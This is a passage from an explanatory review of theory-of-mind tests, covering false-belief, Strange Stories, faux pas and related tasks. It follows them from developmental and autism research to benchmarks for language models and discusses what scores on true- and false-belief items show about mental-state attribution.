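# Theory of mind tests for AI models: what the criticisms from developmental and autism research imply

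## Theory of mind, its tests and how they came to be given to AI models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and feelings to others and use these to explain or predict their behaviour. People use it when they see a neighbour patting her pockets at a locked door and infer that she thinks she has lost her keys. Psychologists have tested for it since the late 1970s, first in a chimpanzee and then in young children, autistic people, and people with schizophrenia or brain injuries. Since about 2018, computer scientists have been rewriting the same tests as text and giving them to AI models.

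Current models score well on most of the older tests. Their scores are hard to interpret, because researchers in child development and autism have argued for decades about whether the tests measure theory of mind even in people. Their arguments also apply to models, but don't always lead to the same conclusion. A feature that makes a test unfairly hard for a three-year-old may make no difference to a model. A model trained on the psychologists' own papers may also be able to use shortcuts that no three-year-old would find.

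### Why false belief became the decisive case

Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" in an article that asked whether chimpanzees have one. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". They called this a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them can help predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, trying to reach bananas that were too high, outside the bars or behind a box. The trainer paused each tape at its last five seconds, handed Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid cueing her unintentionally. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the same problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of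 a box before moving it.

Premack and Woodruff interpreted Sarah's choices to mean that she saw the actor as wanting the bananas and knowing how to reach them. They conceded that the experiment could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it, or picked the picture of what she would have done in the cage herself.

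Several philosophers took up the problem in the same journal. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, asked why Sarah could not have predicted the actor's behaviour by "purely behavioural computations", with no step that concerned his mind. He argued that an observer may credit her with beliefs about beliefs only where the behavioural explanation would be far more complicated than the mental one. He therefore wanted experiments about what the actor believes of one particular situation, such as having the chimpanzee see someone turn a key or sneak a box away while the actor is not looking. Bennett also pointed out that an action shows what someone believes only if we assume something about what they want, and vice versa.

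Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, arrived at much the same design, with children at a Punch and Judy show as his example. They squeal as Punch prepares to throw a box off a cliff, because they saw Judy climb out while his back was turned and they know he thinks she is still inside. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, restate the logic with a piece of chocolate. Suppose the chocolate is in a basket and a hungry person goes looking for food. An observer can predict that the person will search the basket by thinking about the person's belief, or simply by knowing where the chocolate is, so a correct prediction does not reveal which method the observer used. If someone moves the chocolate while the person is out, an observer who thinks about the person's belief will predict a search in the basket, while one who goes by the chocolate's location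 will predict a search in the new place.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. In their best-known sketch, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to another cupboard while he is out playing. The child says or shows where Maxi will look when he comes back. To answer correctly, the child has to keep track of both Maxi's false belief and where the chocolate really is. Wimmer and Perner gave each child two such sketches. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered both correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

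The false belief question has one right answer, and children's answers change sharply with age. This gave developmental psychologists a change they could measure, and hundreds of studies followed. But understanding false beliefs is only part of theory of mind. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes children's understanding of minds as developing gradually from simple desires to false beliefs, so a false belief test measures a late stage of that development. Dennett and Bennett had chosen false belief because it cleanly separates two explanations, not because it is central to social life.

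### The 1985 study of autistic children

Two years after Wimmer and Perner's study, *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a simpler version of the task to test a hypothesis about autism. The hypothesis was that autistic children have trouble with metarepresentation, the capacity to represent someone else's representation of the world. If so, they should be unable to attribute beliefs to other people, which could explain much of their social difficulty.

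The study compared 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 preschool children with no diagnosis. The autistic children were the oldest, at nearly twelve on average, and the preschoolers were about four and a half. The autistic children scored higher than the children with Down's syndrome on tests of verbal and non-verbal ability, so if only the autistic children failed the theory of mind test, general intellectual delay could not be the reason.

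An experimenter sat across from each child with two dolls, Sally and Anne, and first checked that the child knew which was which. Sally put a marble in her basket and left. Anne moved the marble to her own box. Sally came back, and the experimenter asked where Sally would look for her marble. The experimenter also asked two control questions, where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning. A child who missed either one had lost track of the story, so a wrong answer about Sally would not show whether the child understood beliefs. The experimenter ran the scene a second time but moved the marble to the experimenter's own pocket, so that a child could not succeed just by avoiding the box.

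Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 preschoolers (85%) and 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%) were right both times, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%) were. The other 16 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group do not use a theory of mind, and that this deficit is specific and separate from general intelligence. The design strongly supports a narrower claim, that sixteen of the twenty autistic children followed the story but did not answer from Sally's point of view. A single question about two dolls is weak evidence that they lacked an ability, and the other four children did answer from Sally's point of view. Later studies have often failed to find the group difference. The paper nevertheless set the pattern for the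 next two decades, in which psychologists built harder and harder tests, many of them for autistic people who passed this one.

### The tests

The Sally–Anne scene is one form of the unexpected-transfer task, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. This is a type of false-belief task, a test of predicting what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. To pass, the child must name or point to the object's old location, and normally must also answer the control questions correctly.

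Perner and colleagues developed the unexpected-contents task in the mid-1980s, also for preschool children. The experimenter shows the child a Smarties tube and asks what is in it. The child says sweets, and the experimenter opens the tube to reveal a pencil, then closes it. The experimenter then asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think the tube contains. The correct answer is "sweets". In some versions the experimenter instead asks what the child thought was in the tube before it was opened, and younger children often insist that they thought it was a pencil all along.

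A second-order false belief is a mistaken belief about what another person thinks. Perner and Wimmer made their version of the test in 1985 for children of five to ten. In the story, John and Mary both see an ice-cream van in the park. The driver tells John that he is moving to the church and later, without John's knowledge, tells Mary as well. Mary then sets off for an ice cream, and the experimenter asks the child where John thinks she has gone. The right answer is the park. The experimenter usually asks for a reason as well, because a child who guesses between the two places will be right half the time.

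In 1994 Francesca Happé published the Strange Stories, a test for autistic people who could already pass both levels of false-belief task. In each short story, a character says something that is not literally true, such as a lie, a joke, a sarcastic remark or a figure of speech. In one, a girl who has hoped for a rabbit unwraps a set of encyclopaedias and tells her parents it is just what she wanted. The test-taker says whether that was true and explains why she said it. A scorer typically gives more credit to an explanation that mentions the girl's wish to spare her parents' feelings than to one that mentions only the books.

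Rhiannon Corcoran, Gavin Mercer and Christopher Frith devised the hinting task in 1995 for people with schizophrenia. In one item, a man arrives at a colleague's office after a long, hot drive. She immediately starts talking about business, and he remarks on how long and hot the journey was. The examiner asks what he really means. An answer such as "he would like a drink" scores two points. If the test-taker misses the hint, the examiner reads out a plainer one, and a correct answer then scores one point.

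In the faux pas test, a speaker unknowingly says something hurtful. In one story, a woman visits a friend's new flat and tells her that the curtains are horrible and she should replace them, when the friend has just bought them. Test-takers must say whether anyone said something they should not have, what it was, and whether the visitor knew who had chosen the curtains. To get credit, they must recognise both that the remark was hurtful and that the visitor did not know it would be. Some stories contain no faux pas, to identify people who report one in every story. Valerie Stone, Simon Baron-Cohen and Robert Knight used an adult version in 1998 with people who had damage to the frontal lobes, and a version for autistic children followed a year later.

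Two of the standard tests don't use a story. One is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (Eyes Test), whose revised version has 36 photographs of the eye region of a face. The test-taker chooses which of four mental-state words, such as playful, comforting, irritated and bored, best fits each photograph, and gets a point for matching the answer key, whose basis is disputed. Baron-Cohen and his group made the test for autistic adults of average or high intelligence, for whom the false-belief tasks were too easy. A shorter children's version appeared in 2001 in *Studies of Theory of Mind*, in which Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues compared how children with Asperger syndrome reason about people and about physical objects.

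Frances Abell, Happé and Uta Frith published the animated-shapes test in 2000 for work with autistic children. It shows two triangles moving around a screen. In some films they drift at random, in others one chases the other, and in the most informative ones, one seems to coax or trick the other. Viewers describe the films in their own words, and raters score how far each description refers to mental states and whether it fits what the animators intended.

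### From a puppet scene to a prompt

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given some text, called a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible continuation, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes the model more likely to answer questions helpfully.

To give such a model the Sally–Anne task, a researcher writes out the scene. Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally then returns, and the model is asked where she will look. The control questions are also asked about this text. Much of the task can be fairly adapted this way, but the child in 1985 had to notice that Sally was out of sight, whereas a researcher writing a prompt has to decide whether to mention it. Including a sentence such as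 "Sally does not see this" gives the model part of the inference. For tests that use photographs or films, the researcher faces a harder choice between using a model that accepts images and writing a description that already interprets the picture.

Researchers commonly score the answer in one of three ways. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) found all three in use across about forty test sets and task designs.

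In a multiple-choice test, the model picks a lettered option and a program checks the letter. Scoring is easy and exact, but the right answer is among the options shown, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. In a free-text test, the model writes its own reply, which is closer to how a psychologist questions a child. A person or a program must then judge whether the reply is right. A third method suits models that haven't been trained to answer questions. The researcher stops the text just before the answer, after "Sally will look for the marble in the", and compares the probabilities the model gives to "basket" and "box".

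### From ToMi to CogToM and CoMMET

The earliest test sets for language models adapted one human test, unexpected transfer, and little else. ToMi, which Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel released in 2019, improved on a set that Aida Nematzadeh and colleagues had published the year before. A program fills in templates to produce many stories like the Sally–Anne task, in which people enter rooms, move objects between containers and leave. The questions cover first- and second-order belief, reality and memory. Other groups later extended this approach. Hi-ToM (2023) added more deeply nested beliefs, and FANToM (2023) used conversations that characters miss part of. Michal Kosinski's much-discussed study, published in 2024, also used 40 false-belief tasks.

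Researchers also began giving models the story tests around this time. FauxPas-EAI (2023) adapted the faux pas test. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave models tests including false belief, hinting, faux pas and Strange Stories, and compared the models with human adults on the same items. ToMBench, also from 2024, combined eight kinds of task and sorted them using the ATOMS scheme, which Cindy Beaudoin and colleagues had developed from a review of measures for young children. ATOMS has seven categories: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what someone can see or hear), knowledge, beliefs and non-literal communication. ToMBench covered all of them except percepts.

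*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) covers a broad range of tests, with 46 tasks and 8,513 questions in Chinese and English. Nearly every task is based on a named human study. The set includes unexpected transfer, unexpected contents, second-order belief, hinting and faux pas, and eleven tasks come from the Strange Stories. Others come from work with much younger children, such as a task in which an adult prefers the food the child dislikes. Four tasks are new. The set does not include the Eyes Test or the animated shapes.

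CogToM takes the plots of the tests in these sources more than the tests themselves. The team rewrote every test as a written scene with four answer options, so a test-taker given a Strange Story now has to recognize a good explanation rather than write one. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, drafted additional scenes for 44 of the 46 tasks. Graduate students in philosophy and AI then answered the questions in independent pairs, and the team revised or discarded items where the answers differed. When testing a model, the team prompts it to reply with a letter and no reasoning. They run each question five times with the options in different orders and average the scores.

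Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, and the best of late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall. On the kinds of task found in earlier test sets, the models averaged 90 to 100% accuracy on most questions. The low scores were on percept questions, which concern what a person standing somewhere else would see. The median there was roughly 20%. GPT-5.1 was also used to write the items, which is a reason to treat its score with some care.

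*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is based on a single test, the Theory of Mind Booklet, which Hilary Richardson and colleagues used in a study of children aged three to twelve. An adult reads the child an illustrated story and pauses to ask questions, beginning with what people want and working up to sarcasm, second-order belief and moral blame. CoMMET keeps this format, giving the model a piece of the story, often with a picture, and asking a question that it answers in free text. In many of the stories, the model is told whether its answer was right before it receives the next piece.

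In one example, a boy named Leo asks his mother for a red toy car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants the blue robot. The shop is noisy and she does not hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys the robot and tells Leo she is sorry, the toy he asked for was gone. Leo is surprised when he opens the bag. A full explanation of his surprise has to say that he did not know his mother had missed his second request, so he thought she meant the robot was gone.

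The set contains 591 stories, 1,976 questions and 844 images. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the stories from the booklet's originals, and a companion model drew the pictures. The team had to correct about 567 of the pictures. The reviewers also found stories so explicit that they gave away the answer, which can happen whenever someone puts a puppet scene into words. Another Gemini model grades the replies against a reference answer, and a story counts as correct only if the tested model answers all of its questions correctly.

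By that strict measure, when the text held all the necessary information, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 93% of the stories right, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 87% and human adults got 76%. When the answer depended on a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 got 62.5%, GPT-5.4 got 54% and the adults got 52%. Chen and colleagues attributed the human errors mainly to overthinking and missed details. That is plausible, and it means that some of the gap between people and models on a test of theory of mind comes from differences in how carefully they read.

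### From answers to an ability, and from the ability to conduct

A construct is the unobserved ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of that construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for cases where there is no independent measure to check the test against. An employer can check a typing test by watching people type, but nobody can directly observe anxiety or theory of mind to check a test of them.

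Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating what a construct should be related to and then checking whether test scores show those relationships. If a test measures theory of mind, its scores should rise as children grow, agree with scores on other theory of mind tests, and relate somewhat to how people get on with others. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or how the study was run, and the failure alone does not show which. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, apply this reasoning to autism research and argue that poor agreement among the tests undermines the construct validity of theory of mind.

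The 1985 finding that autistic children fail the Sally–Anne task was used as evidence about autism, on the assumption that the task measures theory of mind. Wimmer and a colleague, Viktor Weichbold, later argued that the finding supports the task, because social difficulties are part of the definition of autism. Each argument is reasonable alone, but combining them means using the same finding to support both the theory and the test, so some independent evidence is needed.

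Any claim about a model's theory of mind depends on three inferences: from the model's answers to a score, from the score to an ability, and from the ability to what the model will do in other settings. Baron-Cohen and colleagues made the same kinds of inference in 1985. They used where a child pointed to score the child as failing, inferred from the failure that the child lacked a theory of mind, and used that lack to explain autistic children's social difficulties outside the laboratory.

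Scoring a test requires a correct answer key and a reliable judge. In the Sally–Anne task, the correct answer follows from the story, but a test that asks which word best fits a pair of eyes has no story to base its key on. When answers are free text, a second model may mark them.

Inferring an ability from the score requires much more. The item has to require the test-taker to attribute a mental state. Researchers have to rule out the possibility that a failure came from the task's other demands, such as vocabulary, memory or spatial reasoning. They also have to rule out other ways of reaching a correct answer, which was Bennett's worry about Sarah. It also helps if different tests agree, and if a given score means the same thing for different kinds of test-taker. Psychologists can take a good deal for granted with children, since a four-year-old who passes has not met thousands of written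 versions of the Sally–Anne story.

The last inference, to a model's conduct, is the one its users care about. A tutoring program should detect what a pupil has misunderstood and change its explanation, whether or not it can predict where Sally will look. Chen and colleagues do not draw this inference from their own results. They describe CoMMET scores as task-specific evidence about behaviour and warn against taking them as proof that a model can reliably infer people's mental states in health care, hiring or the courts.

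## What a test item must require before it measures the attribution of mental states

A right answer is evidence of theory of mind only if the test-taker could not easily have reached it some other way. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti turned this idea into two criteria in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), a review of the classic tests. An item must require the test-taker to represent someone's mental state (the mentalizing criterion) and must also require them to keep that state apart from their own (the non-merging criterion). "Mentalizing" means attributing mental states, and 66% of the experts polled for *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* used it as a strict synonym for theory of mind.

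Quesque and Rossetti concluded that most of the classic tests do not require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state at all.

### How the standard tests fare

The Sally–Anne question meets both criteria. The test-taker knows that the marble is in the box, so to answer "basket" they must consider a view of the marble that differs from their own. The Smarties tube and ice-cream van tasks meet the criteria for the same reason. Quesque and Rossetti judged false-belief tasks an adequate measure of theory of mind, according to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*.

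*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* summarises a review by Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in which the Strange Stories also pass but the Eyes Test and animated shapes fail. A reader of the encyclopaedia story knows that the girl is disappointed and has to explain what she wants her parents to believe instead. In the Eyes Test, someone who matches "playful" to a pair of eyes may only be recognising and labelling an expression. The review *Mentalising and depression* makes this point about facial emotions in general: a person can name one without forming any idea of what the other person is feeling or why. The photograph also does not contrast the other person's state with the test-taker's own. The animated shapes face a similar objection, since a viewer may only be recognising a pattern of movement as coaxing.

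Some tests meet the criteria only in part. In the faux pas story about the curtains, "Did the visitor know who had chosen them?" requires the test-taker to set aside something they know themselves, but they can answer "Did anyone say something they should not have?" without doing so, by applying a general rule against insulting a host's furnishings. The hinting task requires the test-taker to work out what the speaker wants, but they have no competing view to keep separate. A total score on either test therefore mixes stronger and weaker evidence.

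Phillips and Norby, in *Factive Theory of Mind*, agree that keeping another's understanding separate from one's own is essential, but argue that tracking what others know can show this as well as tracking false beliefs can. A guest who keeps quiet about a surprise party attributes ignorance to the host, not a false belief. They cite an experiment in which rhesus macaques could steal a grape from a silent box or a noisy one. When the experimenter was not looking, 12 of 14 monkeys chose the silent box. When he was watching, so silence could not help, 11 of 16 chose the noisy one. By this argument, CogToM's questions about what a person standing elsewhere would see can also meet the non-merging criterion, though nobody in them is mistaken.

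Test scores also give a reason to doubt that the animated shapes measure only perception, since a purely perceptual test should have little in common with the Strange Stories. Montgomery and colleagues gave a set of tests to 207 young adults and found mostly very weak correlations. The strongest was between the Strange Stories and higher-order false belief, as the criteria would suggest, but the animated shapes belonged to the same statistical factor. Montgomery and colleagues' explanation is that all three tests involve explaining characters' actions within a story. The shared factor is only weak evidence, though, because two tests can correlate when both reward fluent description, and this factor was related to vocabulary.

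Non-merging is also a matter of degree in people. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found in 2007 that adults who know where an object really is overestimate the chance that a mistaken character will look there. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes this result as a point of comparison for models. Language models have a related problem because they normally receive the whole story. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) calls this "omniscient knowledge" and points out that it makes it hard to tell whether an answer reflects the character's belief or the model's access to the full story.

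Some evidence suggests that models internally distinguish what a story's protagonist believes from what the all-knowing reader knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could identify both the protagonist's belief and the reader's knowledge. The signal for the protagonist's belief was less stable and changed with prompt details that should not have mattered.

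### Submentalizing

An item can appear to meet both criteria and still be passed without attributing mental states. Cecilia Heyes proposed in 2014 that general processes of attention and memory, which she called submentalizing, produce much of what looks like automatic mindreading. She was challenging the claim that people also mentalize implicitly, in a way that *Measuring Mentalizing Ability* describes as early to develop, fast and efficient but inflexible.

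Dana Samson and colleagues published some of the best-known evidence for implicit mentalizing in 2010. Adults looked at a picture of a room with discs on its walls and a human figure in the middle, and reported how many discs they themselves could see. They were slower when the figure faced only some of the discs, as if they could not help working out its view. Idalmis Santiesteban, Heyes and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with an arrow in place of the figure. The arrow slowed people by a similar amount, even though an arrow can't see. The simplest explanation is that the figure and the arrow both draw attention to one side of the room.

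Later experiments that blocked the figure's view, for instance with opaque goggles, have given conflicting results. Other work suggests that attention does not explain everything. *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* compared human and robot gaze, with a plainly non-biological object as a control. People responded differently to the human and the robot when they had to consider what the agent had in mind, but not when they only had to detect where it was looking.

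Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, take a position between full belief attribution and submentalizing. They argue that someone could pass many false-belief tasks without representing beliefs as such, by tracking a simpler relation called registration, which holds between a person, an object and the place where she last encountered it. Someone who tracks that Sally last registered the marble in the basket can predict that she will go to the basket.

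In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for general-purpose processes inside two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Google's Gemma-2-27B. They wrote matched items of three kinds. In the belief items, Alice sees a food truck on one street, the truck moves after she leaves, and the question is where she would go to find it. In the photograph items, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The third kind is a short computer program that copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old value. All three kinds involve an out-of-date record, but only in the belief items is that record a person's belief.

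Models of this type contain many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Sahin and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from one prompt into another and measured how much the answer shifted. They found one group of heads that responded to whether the record and the world had diverged, and a later group that retrieved the answer. Qwen used largely the same divergence heads for all three kinds of item. The pattern of effects across heads correlated at 0.87 between beliefs and code and at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

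The team then pushed these heads towards the state they take when a record is out of date. A push calculated from photograph items shifted Qwen's answers about Alice slightly more than one calculated from belief items. But the transfer was uneven, and on photograph items a push calculated from code had only 23% of the effect of one calculated from photographs.

In people, a region at the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, though researchers dispute what this means. Sahin and colleagues found no such difference in the attention heads they identified. They do not rule out belief-specific machinery elsewhere in the models, their stories came from only three simple templates, and both models date from 2024. The result is still a practical reason to include photograph items as controls, because a model that does equally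 well on them may be using a skill that isn't specific to minds.

### Children who fail when the belief is true

A true-belief control tells the same story as a false-belief item, except that the character sees the object move. Psychologists introduced it to check whether three-year-olds who failed the false-belief question could follow the plot, and they could. But at about four, when children start to pass the false-belief task, they unexpectedly start to fail the control, predicting that a character who watched the move will still go to the old place. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, cite studies from several laboratories that found this pattern, and report that children pass the control again only at around eight to ten.

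Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (2021), take this as evidence that four-year-olds do not yet understand beliefs. In their account, these children follow a simpler rule: someone who can see the object knows where it is and will act correctly, while someone who cannot see it does not know and will get it wrong. A child using this rule can answer correctly without any notion of what Maxi believes. Maxi did not see his chocolate move, so he will look in the wrong cupboard, and with only two cupboards, that must be the one where he left it.

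The same rule gives the wrong answer on the usual true-belief story. The character watches the move, leaves, and comes back before the question, which keeps the story parallel with the false-belief version. When she returns, she cannot see into the boxes. A child using the rule applies it afresh at that point, concludes that she does not know where the object is, and predicts that she will look in the wrong box.

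Fabricius and colleagues support this with data from 580 children aged four to seven. The children did not distinguish between characters with a false belief and characters with no belief. When they justified correct answers, they did not mention what the character falsely believed. Researchers disagree about how much theory of mind the rule involves. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes it as attributing no mental states. But a child who reasons "she does not know" has attributed ignorance, which Phillips and Norby would count as theory of mind.

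Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how children understand the question. Everyone present, including the character, has just watched the object move when an adult asks where the character will look. People rarely ask what someone believes unless that person might be wrong, so the child looks for a catch. Three-year-olds take the question literally and answer it correctly. In earlier experiments by Rakoczy's group, four- to ten-year-olds had no trouble when the task was wordless or when the experimenter warned them that a "baby question" was coming.

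Schidelko and Rakoczy tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven, who watched short films over a video call. In the true-belief films, a cat sees a flower being moved from one box to another. Some versions had the features that should trigger the "did not see" rule: the cat leaves and returns, the experimenter does not remind the child what the cat saw, and the question is where the cat will look *first*. Other versions made the question less odd by adding a cow that did not see the move, so that the child had to answer about one character who was right and one who was wrong.

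The main analysis covered the 117 children who had passed an ordinary false-belief task. When the task had the triggering features but no cow, they were right about the cat only 20% of the time, well below chance. They scored above chance in the other three versions. The deciding version had both the triggering features and the cow. A child who could only use the rule should get the cow right and the cat wrong. Instead, the children answered both questions correctly more often than the 25% expected from guessing, and those who were right about one character tended to be right about the other.

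William Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children had produced this result. In his reanalysis, the seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 90% in the deciding version, while the four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 55%, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that he included children who had failed the initial false-belief task. Among those who had passed it, every age group scored at least 75%. Excluding the children who failed is reasonable, because the puzzle is why children who *pass* false-belief tasks fail the controls. But the 165 children were divided evenly among four versions and four age groups, so each group had only about ten members before this exclusion. Rakoczy and Schidelko also acknowledge that the analysis was exploratory and suggest a compromise in which children understand beliefs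 by age four but sometimes fall back on the simpler rule.

An older experiment, described in *In defense of a developmental dogma* (Rakoczy, 2015), is harder to reconcile with the rule. It uses a soft toy bunny that becomes a carrot when turned inside out. The character sees the bunny go into box 1. While she is away, someone turns it into the carrot and puts it back. She returns and watches the carrot move to box 2. She should now look for the bunny in box 1 and for the carrot in box 2, although she has seen the same events in both cases. Children aged four to six answered both kinds of question better than chance. To explain this, the rule would have to include what the character thought the object was, which is already close to attributing a belief.

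### Why items need scoring in pairs

Whichever explanation is right for children, a test with only false-belief items cannot distinguish belief attribution from a habit of naming the old location. Suppose a test has 100 false-belief items and 100 matching true-belief items, each with two possible locations. The table gives the expected score for several ways of answering. The last column counts a pair as correct only if both items are answered correctly.

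| Way of answering | False-belief items | True-belief items | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the old location | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always the current location | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| "Did not see, so will get it wrong", character stays after the move | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Did not see, so will get it wrong", character leaves and returns | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
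| Attributing the belief | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always names the old location gets a perfect score on false-belief items alone. Averaging in the true-belief items lowers its score to 50%, the same as guessing, and paired scoring lowers it to zero. A good true-belief control has the character watch the move, leave the room and come back, because if she stays, a model using the simpler rule passes every pair.

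A true-belief item cannot measure the attribution of mental states on its own either. When Sally has watched the marble move, her belief matches the test-taker's own, so the item fails the non-merging criterion. It is useful for interpreting the answer to the paired false-belief item.

### True-belief controls on open models

Early tests of language models sometimes included controls of this kind under another name. In 2023 Tomer Ullman took a story about a mislabelled bag of popcorn and made the bag transparent, so the character no longer had a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how GPT-3.5, then a leading model, often passed the original and failed the altered version.

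Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran a more systematic test on 41 models whose parameters are public. They used 192 short passages, made from 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. In one scenario, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David either watches her and then goes out, or is already out. The passage stops just before the location, after either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The versions also vary the order in which the passage mentions the two places. A model was correct if it gave the higher probability to the garage when David had missed the move and to the fridge when he had seen it.

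Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their probabilities according to what David had seen. The average score was 56.4%, barely above chance. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who each completed one passage. Scores rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. These scores average true- and false-belief passages, so they don't show how often a model got both members of a pair right. A model that averaged 74.5% could have done so on anywhere from 49% to 74.5% of pairs.

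The word "thinks" made both people and models more likely to name the old location, whether or not David had seen the move. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks the book is in the box" weakly implies that it is not, since a speaker who was sure would say "knows" or just state the fact. Rakoczy gives a similar explanation of why children fail the controls, which is that a question about belief hints at a mistake. The effect of "thinks" in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range, so exposure to language could be enough to produce it. But the effect of what David had seen was larger in people than in any of the models.

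Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the same 192 passages to trace how this behaviour develops during training. They tested saved copies from different stages of training in two model families, Olmo2 from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from EleutherAI. The Olmo2 models had processed 4 to 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the Pythia models about 300 billion. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest Olmo2 model. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training, so size and a large amount of text were both necessary.

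During the 13-billion-parameter model's initial training, the word "thinks" influenced its answers more than the character's knowledge did. The scores are averages over that training, not final results. On false-belief passages, the model was right 68% of the time with "thinks" and 30% without it. On true-belief passages, it was right 50% of the time with "thinks" and 78% without it. Since the old location is correct for false-belief passages and wrong for true-belief ones, "thinks" raised the rate at which the model favoured the old location by 38 percentage points when the character had missed the move and by 28 points when he had seen it. Whether he had seen the move changed that rate by only 8 to 18 points.

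By the end of initial training, the model scored slightly above chance on false-belief passages without the word "thinks", where a correct answer is the strongest evidence of mentalizing. Further training to follow instructions improved its performance most on those passages, but "thinks" still affected its answers when the belief was true.

Rivière and colleagues then asked instead about the character who moves the object. Marta put the wine in the fridge herself, so she knows it is there. But when the passage ended "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage. It was more likely to do so when David had a false belief, as if it had attributed his ignorance to her.

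To check whether the model had simply lost track of the story, the team wrote 768 more passages with factual endings. The model was good at saying where the object was at the start and at the end, and it learned this before it improved on the belief questions. It also correctly named the character who had moved the object, but it did badly when asked who had put the object in its first place, and tended to name the mover again. A constant preference for the mover's name would produce both results, so the correct answers about who moved the object may not show much understanding. Rewording the questions to differ by only a word or two did not change the results.

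Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than one ability to mentalize. The factual errors support this, because working out that David is mistaken requires knowing that he put the wine in the garage and that Marta moved it. However, the passages all share one structure, and the models are small by current standards.

### Newer models

Trott and colleagues left out closed frontier models because their makers disclose too little about training. Other 2026 studies of more capable models compare true and false beliefs or include controls, but they use different tasks.

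*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models can plan and act to give someone a particular belief, which was sometimes true and sometimes false. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. People also found false beliefs harder. Four- to six-year-olds show the reverse pattern, but this result does not rule out a habit of choosing an object's old location, because the model was not choosing between two places and can often produce a true belief just by letting someone see the facts.

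*Beyond Belief Nesting* (October 2026) comes closer to the problem of fixed answers. It had four frontier models directly answer questions about beliefs nested inside other beliefs. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% for a single belief to 20% for four levels. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92% to 32.5%. Control questions exposed a familiar weakness in the design. In some stories, each further level of belief depended on an earlier event, so the answer to the most deeply nested question was one of the first places mentioned, and a model could get it right by naming an early location without working through anyone's beliefs.

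## Other abilities the tests demand, and what a failure shows

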